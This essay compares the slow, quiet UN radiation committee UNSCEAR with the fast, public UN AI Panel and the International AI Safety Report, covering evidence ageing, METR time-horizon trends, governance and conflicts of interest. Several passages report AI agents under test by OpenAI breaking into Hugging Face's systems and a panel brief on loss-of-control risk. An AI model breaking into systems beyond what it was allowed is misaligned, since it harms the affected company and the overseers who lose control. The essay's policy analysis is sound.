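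Much of the trouble came from the word "discernible". UNSCEAR said that an increase in thyroid cancer was not likely to be "discernible", meaning that statistics could not detect one. For girls exposed in the womb or by the age of five, UNSCEAR inferred that radiation might cause between about 16 and 50 cases, depending on the model, and calculated that researchers could not detect an excess of 50 or fewer. The press release used "discernible" repeatedly without explaining it, so readers could easily conclude that nobody would fall ill. Parents of girls with thyroid cancer had good reason to care about the difference. More time would not have prevented this misunderstanding, but a sentence in the press release explaining the word might have.

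It is hard to tell what the wider public made of UNSCEAR. In a survey by Japan's environment ministry, about 40 per cent of respondents did not know that there is no scientific evidence of genetic effects on the descendants of people exposed at Fukushima, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *40% misunderstand radiation’s future impact on residents of Fukushima* (2022). The survey did not ask whether they had heard of the committee, but eleven years after the accident, neither UNSCEAR nor anyone else had got this point across to a large part of the country.

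### Why is UNSCEAR slow?

UNSCEAR can work faster under outside pressure. It wrote its first report in under three years to meet the General Assembly's deadline. It began work on Fukushima in May 2011 and announced its main findings two years later. Its ordinary studies have no such deadline, and some are delayed for years before they start.

In its 2024 report, UNSCEAR told the Assembly that three evaluations due to begin between 2020 and 2024 had not started, and blamed the "limited availability of resources in the secretariat". One concerned the eye, and the other two were apparently the planned studies of the immune system and of radiation's effects on health other than cancer. The committee also could not draw up a detailed timetable for the next five years because it did not know how much money it would have.

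Two studies that the committee agreed on at the same session in 2020 help to distinguish delay caused by careful review from delay caused by a lack of resources. The study of the heart and circulation began in 2021, and the committee approved it in 2025. The study of the nervous system had to wait for resources until 2023. In its 2024 timetable, which it later extended, the committee expected to approve that study in 2027, seven years after the decision. The experts had not started work during the first three of those years, so that part of the delay did not make the review more careful.

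The review itself has slowed for better reasons. UNSCEAR says it needs more resources because it has more and more literature to cover and has adopted more formal methods. Experts could once choose the papers they considered important, but they now have to search databases systematically and assess each study's quality against agreed criteria, which makes it harder to overlook inconvenient results.

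Governments also slow the committee down. UNSCEAR asked states for data for its study of public exposure, which estimates how much radiation ordinary people receive from nature and from human activities. By December 2023, 61 had sent data, less than a third of the UN's members. The UN Information Service quoted the chair's appeal for more, especially from Africa, Latin America and Asia. UNSCEAR has also asked its secretariat to look into offering the survey's questionnaires in languages other than English, which seems an easy way to get more replies.

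More money would shorten the wait before a study starts and probably the wait between approval and publication, which lasted 13 months for the radiotherapy study. It might also improve the national data. It would do less to speed up the reading and argument, which take up most of the time in a study like the one on the heart.

### What does the time buy?

Radiation can take years to make people ill, so some questions can't be answered early. After Chernobyl, thyroid cancer in children began to rise about four years after the accident. A 2013 report on Fukushima could only predict the health effects. By the end of 2019, researchers had several rounds of scans and could compare districts with higher and lower doses.

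Slow work may also lead to fewer reversals. The update broadly confirmed the first Fukushima report, and nothing in the white papers had overturned it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the committee was reviewing its own work. WHO's faster estimates also held up fairly well. WHO generally overestimated doses, but it also predicted little or no visible increase in cancer for most of Japan. A government that relied on WHO in 2013 would have been too cautious, which is the safer mistake unless it keeps people out of their homes unnecessarily.

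Slow assessment also gives delegations time to object. UNSCEAR could not have shown 27 states a draft on Fukushima within a few weeks of the accident and expected serious comments. China later accepted the findings on health during its quarrel with Japan over the plant's water, which suggests that the time to comment was useful. But dealing with objections does not take years. The radiotherapy study drew more than a thousand comments, and the experts dealt with nearly all of them before the session.

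These benefits come mainly from returning to a question as evidence accumulates, which does not require holding back the first answer. After Fukushima, the public got a rough estimate in 14 months, a better one in about two years and a thorough revision after ten. UNSCEAR would have served people better still by publishing the lower doses as soon as it was confident of them.

### How old is the evidence when someone uses it?

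The years that a body spends on a report are only part of the delay, because people also use the report for years afterwards. Let L be the time from the evidence cut-off (the date after which the experts consider no new research) to publication, and let C be the interval between one report and the next. On the day of publication, the newest evidence is L years old. Just before the next report replaces it, the same evidence is L + C years old. Someone who consults the report at a random moment in between will find, on average, that its newest evidence has an age of

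A = L + C/2

UNSCEAR's study of public exposure has different cut-offs for data and literature. The committee used national data up to December 2023 and reported its conclusions in July 2024, which makes L about half a year. But according to UNSCEAR's synopsis, the literature review runs only to 2020, and the bound volume is dated 2026, which makes L at least five years. The previous study dates from 2008 and its printed volume from 2010, so C is 16 years whether it is counted between studies or between printed volumes.

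The IPCC stopped accepting papers for its 2021 physical-science report at the end of January that year, about six months before the report came out. The previous one had appeared in September 2013.

The General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has set itself a much shorter interval. It published its first report on 1 July 2026 and plans the next for May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report*. The three-month value of L in the table is a guess. It is probably cautious, because another expert assessment, the International AI Safety Report, closed its first edition in early December 2024 and published it eight weeks later.

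| Assessment | L | C | Mean age of newest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR on public exposure, shortest L | 0.5 years | 16 years | 8.5 years |
| UNSCEAR on public exposure, longest L | 5 years | 16 years | 13 years |
| UNSCEAR on Fukushima | 1.4 years | 6.9 years | 4.9 years |
| IPCC on physical science | 0.5 years | 7.9 years | 4.5 years |
| UN panel on AI | 3 months (assumed) | 10 months | 8 months |

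The figure for Fukushima ignores the three white papers, which gave attentive readers more recent evidence. The formula also assumes that people consult a report at a steady rate over its life, but journalists mostly read it in the first week, and regulators may open it only when they next revise their rules.

For slow bodies, the interval between reports (C) matters much more than the delay between cut-off and publication (L). Publishing UNSCEAR's study of public exposure a year sooner after the cut-off would lower the mean age by one year, while returning to the subject every eight years would lower it by four. A yearly report gains about as much from a shorter L as from a shorter C, so a few weeks of editing are worth worrying about.

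Using old evidence does not always do much harm. When UNSCEAR raised its estimate of the average dose from natural radiation from 2.4 to 3.0 millisieverts a year, most of the increase came from radon, whose estimated contribution rose from about 1.3 to 1.8. Radiation levels had not risen, and the committee had kept its method of converting radon into dose, but its radon data now covered more than 60 per cent of the world's population, up from less than 40 per cent. Just before the update, the old figure was a fifth too low, but this would rarely have mattered because average natural doses range from 1 to 14 millisieverts a year depending on where people live.

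### How fast is AI changing?

With AI, both the knowledge and the thing itself change. The most widely used measure of the pace is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent. The chance that the agent succeeds falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

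P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. H is the 50 per cent time horizon, because the agent has an even chance of success when t equals H. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that H measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do half of any given person's two-hour tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

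In its January 2026 revision of these estimates, METR (2026) put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. That is a roughly ninetyfold increase in 32 months. The horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

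If something doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(A/T) in A months. The table applies this formula with A as the mean age of the evidence in a yearly AI report and in an IPCC assessment. The first row uses a deliberately slow guess for the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 8 months | Growth in 4.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 times | 23 times |
| 196 days (METR, 2019–2025) | 2.4 times | about 330 times |
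| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 3.6 times | about 6,000 times |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 4.7 times | about 33,000 times |

The largest numbers are unreliable as literal estimates, because few trends continue unchanged through 15 doublings. But in December 2026, evidence 4.5 years old would date from the middle of 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even with the slow guess in the first row, a panel on the IPCC's timetable would be giving governments an outdated account of AI.

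There are good reasons to doubt exactly how fast AI time horizons have grown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. The early growth from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for such uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

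Ordinary work is a harder test than METR's well-defined tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Task lengths in OpenAI's data also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is a strong objection to using the chart to forecast what AI will do in an office. It is a weaker defence of slow assessment, because evidence would still go out of date very quickly at half or a third of METR's pace.

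The pace may also be increasing. METR examined Anthropic's research in November 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research. If assessors had told governments in early 2025 to expect a doubling every seven months, their careful estimate would have been out of date within two years.

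The tests also go out of date. In January 2026 METR more than doubled its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, but by May it was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with them. METR needs at least a week or two to test one model, so a panel that waits for results on several models is already some weeks behind before anyone starts to write.

### Which findings about AI last longer?

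A finding that AI cannot do something may stop being true within months, though a finding that it can usually stays true. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then judged. The models' work was "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed tests useful. An assessment that reports this result should give the date and the models' names in the same sentence.

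Patterns in AI performance last longer than individual scores. In March 2025 METR found that AI agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones. Twenty months and several generations of models later, they were still weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer. A plausible reason for this to persist is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a program can recognise it immediately than when it takes a year to find out whether a research idea was any good. A government could have relied on the pattern throughout those twenty months, even though every number behind it had changed.

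Facts about people and institutions probably age more slowly too. How long a ministry takes to write a regulation, or who can afford a lawyer after an automated system refuses them a loan, does not change each time a company releases a model. Some effects of AI also need long study, for the same reason that thyroid cancer did. The UN panel's subjects include child safety and the economy. Researchers will need years to find out how growing up with a new model affects a child, although they can test its coding in two weeks.

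The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has warned that governments that wait for firm evidence may lose their chance to act. At Fukushima, the government evacuated people before it had clear evidence. UNSCEAR's later work supported the first evacuation, though it revised many of the dose estimates downward. The officials who ordered the evacuation had decades of radiation research to guide them.

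## Could a scientific panel on AI be quiet, slow or both?

The UN's panel on AI is neither quiet nor slow. It published its first report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members, and its co-chairs presented the report at a televised press briefing. The panel's mandate requires some of this speed and publicity, and the panel chose the rest. National AI institutes test the same technology and attract far less attention, so some bodies can assess AI without working in public.

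### How the UN set up its panel

In September 2024 a group of advisers to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a scientific panel on AI. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) described it as modelled on the IPCC. The advisers wanted the panel to have the IPCC's standing but to report more often, with yearly reports and shorter quarterly digests. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union stressed the panel's scientific independence, while Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, stressed their full inclusion.

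The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one summary report a year. The panel can add thematic briefs, short papers on a single subject, whenever it thinks them necessary. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Like UNSCEAR, the panel does not tell governments what to do. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, the subject most likely to divide rival states.

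The resolution practically rules out UNSCEAR's pace. A five-year study, like the one on radiotherapy, would outlast the members' terms. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate during the session that opens in September 2027, and a slow panel would have published little by then.

The United States let the resolution pass but asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. The Assembly approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage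 a leading state-owned bank. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

A lower profile would not have answered the American objection, because the United States disputed the UN's right to deal with AI at all, before the panel had published anything. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel anyway, as did two Chinese members. An advantage of appointing people in a personal capacity is that experts can serve even if their government opposes the panel. The drawback is that a finding accepted by all 40 members does not commit any of their governments.

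### A report in six weeks

The panel first met on 3 March, when Guterres told the members they were "in a race against time", according to Global Issues' *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026). They elected two famous co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who is the world's most cited computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

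The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half and that its figures ran to May, according to a UN transcript. The newest data were therefore only about a month old, but some still went out of date quickly. The report cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is already outside that range.

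Some decisions about AI are made too quickly even for this panel to inform. In June the US Department of Commerce made the AI company Anthropic disable two of its most capable models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The models came back the night before the panel's report appeared.

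Press coverage was wide and mostly accurate. Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, reported on the technology site Engadget that the panel considered AI neither good nor bad in itself. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted both co-chairs, including Bengio's statement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Jerusalem Post misstated this warning in its headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Readers also misread UNSCEAR's use of the word "discernible", so a low profile does not prevent misreading.

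### A brief in two months

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September. UNSCEAR took 26 months to announce its main findings on Fukushima. The comparison favours the panel, because UNSCEAR had to reconstruct the doses of a whole population, while the brief could rely on investigations that others had finished. According to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, these were the two companies' own accounts and an inquiry by METR.

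Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, had noted before the incident that the briefs would receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel called this one an "advance unedited version", a UN label that normally means UN editors have not yet worked on a text. The label gives little indication of how carefully scientists reviewed it. The panel promised to post updated versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones, whereas an error in an UNSCEAR annex may remain uncorrected for years, until the next study.

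The panel also sought attention for the brief. It timed the release for the week when heads of government were in New York for the General Assembly, and it offered some of its members for interviews. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel was more cautious in the brief itself, where it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and warned that stopping one incident did not prove that people could control more capable agents.

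The next day a story by the news agency AFP, *Facts Over Fear* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), reported that the panel had warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI. The day after that, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio appeared beside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face and called for licensing of the most advanced AI. The danger can be real even if much of the talk about it is overblown, but an official who followed the news that week might have wondered which was the panel's view.

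Bengio's call for licensing is harder to reconcile with the panel's role. In July he had said that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, though he added that he and Ressa, like many scientists, took part in policy debates outside it. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but it is difficult to maintain when a news report describes him as the panel's co-chair two days after the panel has published a brief on the same subject. The Security Council seldom invites UNSCEAR's chairs to speak, which is partly why they are less likely to have this problem.

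### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. An interim edition followed in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before another summit. About a hundred experts contribute to the report, and its staff work in Britain's AI Security Institute. Advisers nominated by some 30 governments comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide the final text. Companies also comment, and those that reviewed one edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

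The Safety Report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, a much narrower subject than the UN AI Panel's. Even so, a year seemed too long to wait between editions, so the Safety Report issued two short updates in October and November 2025, the first on AI's capabilities and the risks they raised, the second on technical safeguards. The United States supported the first full edition but declined to back the second. The UN nominates one of the advisers but does not run the Safety Report, so that decision suggests that American reluctance goes beyond a dislike of UN committees.

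Because the same person heads both assessments, they can easily avoid contradicting each other by accident, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. UNSCEAR and the ICRP have had the same difficulty for decades.

### Thin rules and undisclosed interests

The panel's founders disagreed about how close it should be to governments. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled that developing countries wanted a link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and that richer countries fiercely opposed it. The two sides settled for a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel will set its procedures, whereas in the IPCC all member governments decide them. Oweke worries that a panel isolated from governments may produce findings they consider irrelevant.

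Bengio says the panel's isolation is deliberate. At the July briefing he said that people who had seen governments bargain over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy separate. The panel does have some contact with governments, since its co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. On 19 June, member states repeatedly asked them about the gap between countries that build AI and countries that depend on it. But Oweke is right that this contact is limited. UNSCEAR's delegations have to accept its findings, whereas a government that dislikes the UN AI Panel's report can say it wasn't consulted.

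UNSCEAR also began with informal methods that its scientists devised themselves, so a panel without written rules will not necessarily fail. But UNSCEAR's members did not work for companies that stood to lose billions. Oweke counts four members of the 40-person UN AI Panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. In February, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on rules for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

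A week after the report's release, Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, found that it still left these matters unclear. The report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that grew out of a technology fortune, but does not say how much they gave or on what conditions. It also does not list the members' personal interests. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of improper influence. They are not opposed to the idea of a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, was on the advisory group that recommended it.

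In September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether or not the allegation has merit, the panel would have been in a stronger position if it had published its members' interests in July.

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report smooths over disagreement. The report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described the contents as the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because everything in the report had to be acceptable to all 40 members. The report does show disagreement between studies. For example, it cites an American finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative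 terms, as well as Danish data that show almost no effect. But readers cannot tell whether the members disagree about what this evidence means, or which of them do.

### A definition without developers

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to the report's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He considers it misleading because it leaves people out, and he compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 at least says that a system "is designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN AI Panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives.

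Salvaggio thinks this will affect policy. If AI is described as acting on its own, a law may focus on restraining the system and overlook the company that trained it. He also believes warnings about AI's frightening power are free advertising for the firms that sell it.

The rest of the report partly answers him. He quotes a passage in which the panel traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", and another section explains how a few private firms make most of the important choices. Anyone who read the whole document would understand that people build AI. But legislators often copy definitions and seldom copy text from as far into a report as page 38. His complaint therefore deserves more attention than a quarrel over wording usually would, and the panel could fix the definition in one sentence.

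Many years passed before a philosopher pointed out the value judgement hidden in UNSCEAR's dose estimates, but Salvaggio published his objection within about two weeks, ten months before the panel's next report is due.

### Evidence that may come too late

The UN AI Panel calls its central difficulty the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, the decision may have lost its value. Bengio's example was that a study of AI's effect on employment takes one or two years, so it usually describes systems that companies have already replaced.

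A little arithmetic shows when waiting is a mistake. Suppose that a precaution costs K, and that there is a probability p that a danger is real and would do harm L. A government that acts now pays K and prevents the harm. A government that waits for clear evidence pays K only if the danger turns out to be real, but can then prevent only a share s of the harm. On average, waiting costs p(K + (1 − s)L), so acting now is cheaper if

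K < p(1 − s)L / (1 − p)

If the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and waiting would still let the government prevent half the harm, the precaution is worth taking now if it costs less than an eighteenth of the harm. If waiting would let the government prevent 90 per cent of the harm, the limit falls to a ninetieth. If waiting loses nothing, the government should wait. The model is crude, since precautions rarely prevent all of a harm and clear evidence may never arrive.

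It does show what a scientific panel can contribute before the evidence is clear. Most argument about AI is over p, the chance that a danger is real, but the share s can matter as much and may be easier for experts to estimate. If a government learns in three years that AI has reduced hiring, it can still pay for retraining, although some people will have lost wages that they never recover. It may be able to do very little if it learns only then that it cannot shut down an AI agent. The panel could tell governments which kind of problem they face even if its members disagree about how likely it is.

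The evidence dilemma is a stronger argument for publishing preliminary findings, clearly labelled as such, than for publishing everything quickly. Where s is close to 1, careful work has little downside, and hurried work may lead a government to spend money on a danger that does not exist.

### Four ways to assess AI

A panel can be quiet or prominent, and either kind can be slow or fast, so there are four combinations. The table gives the most likely arrangement for each. Part of the table is guesswork, because no organization has tried all four on AI.

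| Design | Nearest example | Main users | What rivals and companies would disclose | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and slow | UNSCEAR's methods applied to AI | Standards bodies and regulators | Old records and published data | In the next study, years later |
| Quiet and fast | Joint tests by national AI institutes | The institutes and the developers | Unreleased models, but only to trusted governments | Within days, mostly out of sight |
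| Public and slow | An IPCC for AI | Governments in negotiations | Mainly what they have already published | Open review before publication, formal corrections afterwards |
| Public and fast | The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report | Ministers, journalists, and countries with few experts of their own | Known incidents and what suits the discloser | New versions, often after outside criticism |

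**Quiet and slow.** None of the main proposals would have a panel assess AI the way UNSCEAR assesses radiation, and with good reason, since its findings on capabilities would be out of date by the time they were published. But the design suits a few tasks. Ressa complained in July that nobody could compare the energy and water that AI systems use, because there is no common way to measure them. Specialists could spend two years agreeing on one without much harm. Companies might also release five-year-old records of how children used their products, though they would never release current ones. The panel's reports would be for regulators and standards bodies, which can wait for them. The weak point would be undetected errors, because few outsiders would read the reports closely.

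National AI institutes already do some quiet, fast assessment of AI. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes in November 2024, and members have since tested the same models together, once in ten languages. Few newspapers covered the tests. Testing in several languages matters because, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English.

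Companies will show an institute things that they would not give a public panel. In 2025, American government testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Announcing them publicly before they were fixed would have helped attackers.

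The network's main limitation is its membership. China was not a founding member, and sharing unreleased American models with Beijing is hard to imagine at present. The great majority of countries have no institute that can run such tests, so they would have to take the results on trust. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a test was badly designed or an institute was lenient with a national champion.

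Rivals might still share information about accidents, which gives away fewer secrets than sharing a model. The nuclear industry is an encouraging example. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, the companies that run nuclear power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. Both Soviet and Western operators agreed to let teams from other countries inspect their plants and keep the reports confidential. These inspections did not prevent the disaster at Fukushima, whose operator was a member, and afterwards the association began to inspect plants more often. In aviation, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA since 1976, and NASA removes their names and warns others of the hazard. The UN AI Panel's brief points to both industries, as well as cybersecurity, for practices that could be adapted to AI.

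A public but slow AI panel, built like the IPCC, would give governments a say in the questions, the authors and the summary, so they would find its conclusions hard to disown. But governments would guard their positions, as they do over climate, and companies would have years to lobby them. Open review would catch many errors before publication, but it would not help with statements that became wrong after they were written and before delegates approved them.

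Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to get the political advantages of this design without the delay. Their paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a council of 40 states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups. The states would give the panel legitimacy, and the experts would do the science quickly enough to keep up with a fast-moving field. The experts might have reported every year if the council could only suggest subjects, but the panel would probably have slowed towards the IPCC's pace if governments could object to sentences. The Assembly chose 40 individuals instead of 40 states, which avoided this risk but created the distance from governments that worries Oweke.

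The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report are public and fast by design. This approach is most useful to governments that cannot test AI themselves. According to UN figures that the panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. A yearly report in plain language gives their officials a source they can work from.

This design is weakest at obtaining private information. The panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. The September brief could draw on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts because the break-in was already public and both companies had reason to explain themselves. A company that had an embarrassing incident nobody outside had noticed would gain little by reporting it to a panel that holds press conferences.

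Critics can correct the text quickly, as the responses to the *Preliminary Report* show, but corrections rarely reach as many people as the original headline. Lighter review also lets more errors through.

### Combining the designs

The best-known plan for combining these designs is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in August 2024. It proposed that the UN lead a broad assessment involving its member states, while independent scientists write a yearly report solely on the risks of advanced AI. Possible hosts for the yearly report included the network of national institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations. The paper predicted that this narrower report would be faster to produce and face less political bargaining.

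The UN AI Panel already resembles the first track, and the International AI Safety Report resembles the second. But both are public and aim to report yearly, and the same person chairs or co-chairs both. Neither has a regular way to learn from quiet testing. An institute could, for example, tell the panel that three companies had found the same weakness in their agents, without naming the companies or explaining how to exploit it. Such reports would help because, according to the brief on the Hugging Face incident, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

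Sceptical readers can check UNSCEAR's published reasoning, but if a panel relied on confidential tests, they would have to trust both the institute and the company. The panel could reduce this problem by stating which findings rest on evidence that outsiders can see. Rival governments might still reject the other findings, especially if all the testers came from one alliance.

### Can an AI panel stay unnoticed?

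More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the panel's report, and many of them worry about their jobs or their children. UNSCEAR met in private but still made the news while people feared fallout. A UN panel on AI would attract reporters even if it never issued a press release.

The panel could attract less attention by publishing its briefs in an ordinary week and by having its co-chairs leave campaigns for licensing to others until their terms end. According to SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), Guterres promised in February that the panel would bring "less hype, less fear". A duller press release in September would have been closer to that promise.

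Ressa thinks that a quiet panel would fail. She told reporters that careful warnings are quiet by nature, and that in today's media "quiet loses to loud". She has spent years watching false stories spread in the Philippines, and she is probably right if the panel needs to reach the public. Her argument is weaker for the panel's main audience, the officials who draft AI rules, because they will read a UN report whether or not it makes the news. The ozone panels changed the law even though hardly anyone could name them.

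An organisation can also remain obscure while working on a famous subject. AI is widely discussed, but most people have never heard of the network of national institutes that test it. The institutes' work is technical, they publish few verdicts that fit in a headline, and they rarely tell anyone what to do. They would become well known if one of their tests cost a company billions, as the cancer agency IARC did over glyphosate.

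The UN AI Panel can keep one part of UNSCEAR's privacy, the freedom to argue behind closed doors. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish its methods, funding and interests, as well as records of its deliberations. Publishing the first three would address most of the suspicion about the panel and should not make anyone more cautious in meetings. Detailed records of deliberations might, if members reacted as the Federal Reserve's committee did when it learned that outsiders would read its transcripts. The panel could instead print minority views in full and without names, much as UNSCEAR offered to do in the 1950s. Readers would then learn what the members disagreed about, and a scientist employed by Google or nominated by Beijing could still change their mind.
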